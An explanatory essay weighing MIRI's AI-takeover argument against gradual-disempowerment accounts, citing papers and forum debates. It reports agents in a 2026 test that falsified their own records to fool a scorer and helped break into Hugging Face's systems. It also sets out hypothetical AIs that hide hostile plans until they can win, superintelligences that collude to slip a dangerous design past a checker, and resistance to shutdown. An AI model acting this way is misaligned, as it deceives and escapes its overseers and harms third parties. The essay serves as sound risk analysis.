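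MIRI's defenders replied that the window would not change what governments ought to do. They suspected their opponents were too sure what those years would look like and were counting on rescues that nobody could describe in detail. The critic thought this missed the point. Someone who fears an invasion of the United States might not know which coast it will come from and want a larger army either way. Announcing an invasion of the East Coast would still be misleading, because listeners could no longer judge the real argument. MIRI's short essay contains no good answer to this objection.

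Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that an AI would match an AI company's staff at research sometime in 2027. Such an AI could help build its successors, which might make the window short. The forecast is about when the window opens and doesn't settle how long it lasts. Shlegeris responded that there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

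### Can anyone test the theory?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour with AI, make a more basic complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of future superintelligence makes no testable predictions about the AIs that come before it. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

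Barnett and colleagues also reject the evidence in the book's online supplement, which includes blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues think the behavior looks all too human. They expect developers to make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them. They also see a long middle range between being helpless and being able to conquer the world. They place Microsoft in that range because nobody could easily shut the company down, but it could not wipe out humanity.

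The cookie comparison works because we know a lot about colleagues, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no comparable record for superintelligences. The charge of untestability also applies to both sides. If one theory is that AIs will behave well until they can win, and the other is that they will keep behaving well even then, good behaviour by weak AIs doesn't favour either theory. The theories differ in other ways, such as whether capable AIs given ordinary tasks will start gathering access and allies that nobody offered them.

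### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents that were supposed to be isolated noticed traces of one another in a shared software store and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week.

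The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. They believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any string they had got by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some learned to falsify parts of their own records. Others hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 agents helped break into its systems.

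The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. By then the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), which also draws on OpenAI's own report, describes this group of agents as the second of three since May. The second and third groups each emerged after the previous one had been wiped out, and the third took over part of OpenAI itself.

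The incident supports MIRI's account of motive. A goal as minor as a test score led agents to seek access, recruit help and falsify records. According to Patel, OpenAI had been training the model to collaborate and to persist even when a task felt impossible, which closely matches the link MIRI draws between usefulness and tenacity. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, which is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. In the cases the investigators saw, agents falsified records to trick the automated scorer, not people. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

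The episode doesn't confirm the whole theory of Yudkowsky and colleagues, who recount it in their anniversary review of the book. The investigation doesn't show an AI trying to seize the world, and a group of people loyal to one another might also cheat on an exam. Barnett and colleagues had named cheating on tests as a plausible danger, but they treated it as a long way from catastrophe, and here it grew into an attack on another company within days. Barnett and colleagues' remedy also requires developers to notice problems, and OpenAI's staff were largely unaware of the scale of this one as it happened. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

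The incident is much weaker evidence about who would win. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs stopped. For most of the week nobody was trying to fight them, and they wasted much of it on a check that did not exist. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it would need far more than these agents had, including computers that people could not turn off.

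## Why they put slow and structural failures second

MIRI's argument depends on an AI that tries to take control. People might also lose control without such an AI, by handing over one job after another to machines that follow orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Even without a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated bid for power by AIs, they see a substantial risk that humanity ends up permanently powerless.

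### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought. A ruler who lets the population starve, for example, soon has no soldiers, clerks or taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this unintended influence because we have never seen a society without it. AI could remove it by doing the work better and more cheaply, and those who kept relying on people would lose out to those who replaced them.

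Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that relies on taxes on AI profits. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, of which 70 come from wages, 10 from AI companies and 20 from elsewhere. An epidemic that keeps a tenth of the workforce at home costs it 7 units, so even a selfish finance minister wants good hospitals. Now suppose AI does most of the work, so that wages bring in 5 units and AI companies 75. The same epidemic costs half a unit, but the government could lose 75 if the AI companies moved abroad. The minister can still look after the public but no longer has to. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a state would have little incentive to ensure its citizens' representation.

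Norway has earned a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so income that doesn't depend on workers isn't enough to end representation. But Norway needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army, and a state with capable enough AI might not need people for those jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst past regimes relied on people. This left people some influence, and the regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs.

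Losing influence in one system also makes it harder to keep influence in the others. If voters try to protect jobs by law, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and persuading the public. This leads to weaker laws, more replacement and more profit. Governments may also use AI to shape what people believe, which makes protests harder to organise. Eventually people may not control enough resources to feed themselves, even though nobody wanted that outcome.

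Christiano described something similar in one half of *What failure looks like* (2019), where AI gets steadily better at whatever people can measure, such as reported crime, while people lose the ability to steer towards what they care about, such as actual safety. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes accumulative risk as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

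Some people who worry about AI don't find this convincing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects the economic argument as Kulveit and colleagues state it. It gives more credit to a version in which AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, which it compares to Christiano's. But it considers even that version perhaps plausible at most.

### Would superintelligence come first?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have answered Kulveit and colleagues directly, so we have to infer their answer from arguments they made for other purposes. The simplest is about timing. MIRI expects AI to go quickly from human level to superintelligence, whereas economies need years to replace their workers, and states and cultures may take longer to stop depending on people. If that decline would take thirty years and a superintelligence takes over in the third, the takeover comes before most of the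 decline has happened.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that the gradual accounts assume that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption helps MIRI's case, because anyone who holds it has to explain why decades of progress would not produce a superintelligence before people had finished losing influence, or why that superintelligence would leave people alone.

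The decline might not take thirty years, though. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have sometimes changed radically within a few years. The decline could also do serious damage before it finished. MIRI itself warns that shutting AI down will become more costly as it becomes entangled with the economy, and that it may soon be too late to keep critical infrastructure independent of AI. By the third year, hospitals and power grids might already depend on the AI systems that a government would have to switch off.

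Yudkowsky ranks structural failure second to takeover as a way for the world to end, but he relies heavily on it to explain why nobody would prevent a takeover. He expects careless companies to press on when careful ones stop. In September 2021 he predicted that developers who saw an AI plotting would find reasons to carry on. He doubted that even an AI disaster would prompt useful action, since Covid-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and changed the country's institutions very little.

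### "Slow motion doom"

Yudkowsky made those predictions in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Tallinn gave some probability to "slow motion doom", because an AI would try to maximise its chance of winning, not its speed. Yudkowsky thought this would not look slow to people. He described an AI that hides every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%, and acts only when the loss from waiting longer would exceed the gain.

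Suppose a misaligned superintelligence could raise its chance of taking over from 99% to 99.9% by preparing for another week. The delay would put a few distant galaxies out of its reach forever and carry a one-in-a-thousand chance that people start a rival superintelligence. The extra week would gain 0.9 percentage points and lose little more than 0.1, so the AI would wait, and people would notice nothing until they all died within seconds.

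A peaceful decade in which people came to rely on AI for nearly everything might be the last stage of a concealed takeover. Calm and growing dependence therefore wouldn't show whether the danger was structural or a takeover. If dependence is enough to leave people powerless, the further claim that an AI is secretly planning a takeover needs its own evidence.

Yudkowsky described what some of that evidence might look like. He thought it more likely than not that an AI would realize it could gain by taking over before it realized it should hide this, in which case it would plot openly for a time. When the plotting stopped, alert developers would suspect that the AI had learned to conceal it, but he expected real developers to credit their latest training method.

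The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages about how to deceive a scorer, and investigators could later read them. This resembles the open stage on a very small scale. A drop in such incidents wouldn't show whether developers had fixed the problem or the agents had become better at hiding it.

### Bargains between superintelligences

Kulveit argues that companies and governments hand over control because their rivals will overtake them if they don't. Yudkowsky disagrees with people who hope this rivalry will also protect humanity by leading competing AIs to keep one another in check. In point 34 of "AGI Ruin", on MIRI's website, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another and leave people out, because they could reason about each other's code well enough to know which promises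 would hold, something people could not do.

In Yudkowsky's example in point 35, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the design. The designer's hidden goal is to make as many staples as possible, and the checker's is to make as many paperclips as possible. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment, it can expect more paperclips from approving the design than from reporting it. The developers see two separate AIs agree that the machines are safe. If superintelligences can bargain like this, competition between them ends early, and a coalition takes over before any slow decline is complete.

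The bargain requires each AI to understand the other extremely well. Developers cannot read a neural network's goals, and it isn't clear that a superintelligence could read another's reliably enough to risk everything on the deal. Both AIs also have to be misaligned, because a checker that really wanted to catch dangerous designs would have no reason to let one through in exchange for half the universe.

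Yudkowsky's argument also gives some reason for hope, because AIs that could make binding agreements in pursuit of their own goals could also make them on behalf of owners they were loyal to. One of Kulveit's co-authors, on LessWrong, called it an open question whether people find it easier or harder to solve collective problems as everyone gets smarter together. Suppose several small states in an arms race each have an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to make an irreversible threat. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligences can make binding agreements with one another, aligned diplomats are more likely to end the race, and structural failure becomes easier to avoid.

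### Who would control it?

People who worry about misuse, or about a small group using AI to rule everyone else, assume that somebody controls the AI. MIRI argues that nobody would control an artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with present methods. As MIRI puts it, you don't have the ASI, "the ASI has you". In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky compares the field to engineers who make sure a bridge and its pot of gold stay in the right hands, but never ask how strong the steel must be to keep the bridge standing.

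This argument applies only to systems that nobody can control. People have much more control over the weaker systems that come first, and those may be enough for a coup or an engineered plague. MIRI's governance researchers take these dangers seriously. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls loss of control the default outcome of building a superintelligence soon, but also lists misuse, war between great powers and the lock-in of harmful conditions, such as a permanent world dictatorship. It judges how much of each risk four possible futures would involve:

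| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch and halt frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build and control the strongest AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

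Gradual disempowerment is not one of the four risks, although a broad reading of lock-in would include it. MIRI's preferred policy, a halt, does least well on lock-in. The researchers rate a halt no better on that risk than leaving the companies alone, and an authority able to stop AI projects anywhere on Earth would hold a great deal of power.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, argues that the whole debate gives too much weight to control. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power that superintelligence confers, whether a person or a machine wields it. Superintelligence might make it easy to discover and use a technology capable of killing most of humanity.

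He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult in which some leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world. It had more than 10,000 recruits, and police found that it had enough sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. A superintelligence could supply the competence the cult lacked. An aligned AI might refuse to help, but people can undo the alignment. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent.

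Nielsen also thinks alignment work brings the danger closer. Christiano developed a method of training AI on human ratings, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success helped start the race to superintelligence. Nielsen does not deny that an AI could go rogue, as MIRI expects. But the cultist needs an AI that obeys, so as alignment improves, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from people.

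### Would alignment be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, disagreed on LessWrong. He argued that if people had AIs that were reliably loyal to them, shareholders and ministers would ask those AIs whether a proposed change would make them lose power, and would reject any change that did. In his view, they would do this out of ordinary selfishness, without needing to coordinate.

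Kulveit replied that Greenblatt overestimated how much even powerful people control their institutions. Prime ministers and chief executives partly serve the needs of the organisation they lead, mostly without realising it. He imagined an AI adviser telling a citizen that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government would stop this. The adviser then says it can't legally help with such a reform and offers mental health advice instead.

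A critic of Greenblatt's position suggested a simple model in which Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the critic expected it to be Team A, with its people no longer in control.

Greenblatt answered that B's AI could pursue power just as A's did and let its owners decide later how to use that power. Keeping the owners alive would cost almost nothing, since feeding everyone on Earth takes about 1% of world output. B would then win almost half the time. If alignment were still unsolved, B might have to pause for a month to work on it. If B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it would still finish first in a third of cases after the pause. If the month's work succeeds half the time, B wins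 with its people in charge in one case out of six. Greenblatt called this a failure to solve alignment, not gradual disempowerment. He thought B would have to give up power for safety only once, whereas his critic expected the trade-off to persist.

They also meant different things by humans keeping control. Greenblatt claimed only that some people would keep it, and he didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. Another commenter extended the argument to a world in which one to three people hold all the power and feed everyone else. Alignment might therefore save the human species and still leave nearly everyone powerless. That outcome would count as solving alignment by Yudkowsky's low bar, which requires only that some people survive.

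Another participant argued that the right kind of alignment would remove the problem. A corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off, would work as an extension of its user, more like a prosthetic leg than a servant. But in point 23 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't seek it. The difficulty is instrumental convergence, which gives almost any capable planner a reason to resist being switched off. If corrigibility is the remedy for structural failure, developers have to solve much of MIRI's problem first, because they cannot yet make an AI corrigible. This supports MIRI's ranking better than the argument from timing does, because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

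Kulveit's co-author was not sure that loyal AIs would be enough even then. The co-author imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who sincerely represent them, but companies keep bidding for the land and the government keeps taxing it. The advocates see what is happening but can't create wealth as fast as people with no monkeys to look after. Eventually the monkeys sell the forest and go broke paying rent.

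### A halt, or protection for human influence

MIRI wants governments to build an off switch by identifying everyone developing frontier AI, tracking the hardware, confining the work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing on who can order a shutdown. MIRI argues that this would also help in smaller emergencies, such as AIs that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists slower disruption of society among the advantages of a halt, so a halt would give people more time to deal with structural failure as well as takeover. But if the halt applied only to frontier systems, companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already had. MIRI's researchers also call a halt difficult to implement and an incomplete strategy.

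Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have lost, find ways to protect what remains and study how large numbers of AIs and institutions affect one another. They emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts that much of the work will involve managing AI's place in society and making sure people can meet their needs. That could be harder to enforce than a halt to frontier training, because only a few companies train frontier models, in very large data centres, while millions of employers decide whether to replace workers with AI.

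Nielsen asks whether each safety project makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. He favours the second kind, including technology that protects people against attack, though he admits he can't see a complete route to success. MIRI's researchers are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

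The two programmes overlap more than the dispute suggests. Keeping hospitals, power grids and ministries able to run without AI helps both, because their staff keep some bargaining power and a government can switch the AI off without shutting them down. But the programmes compete for money and researchers. When a reader asked how to divide the effort, Kulveit's co-author replied that work on AIs that might turn against their makers was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was much less ready for researchers to start work on.
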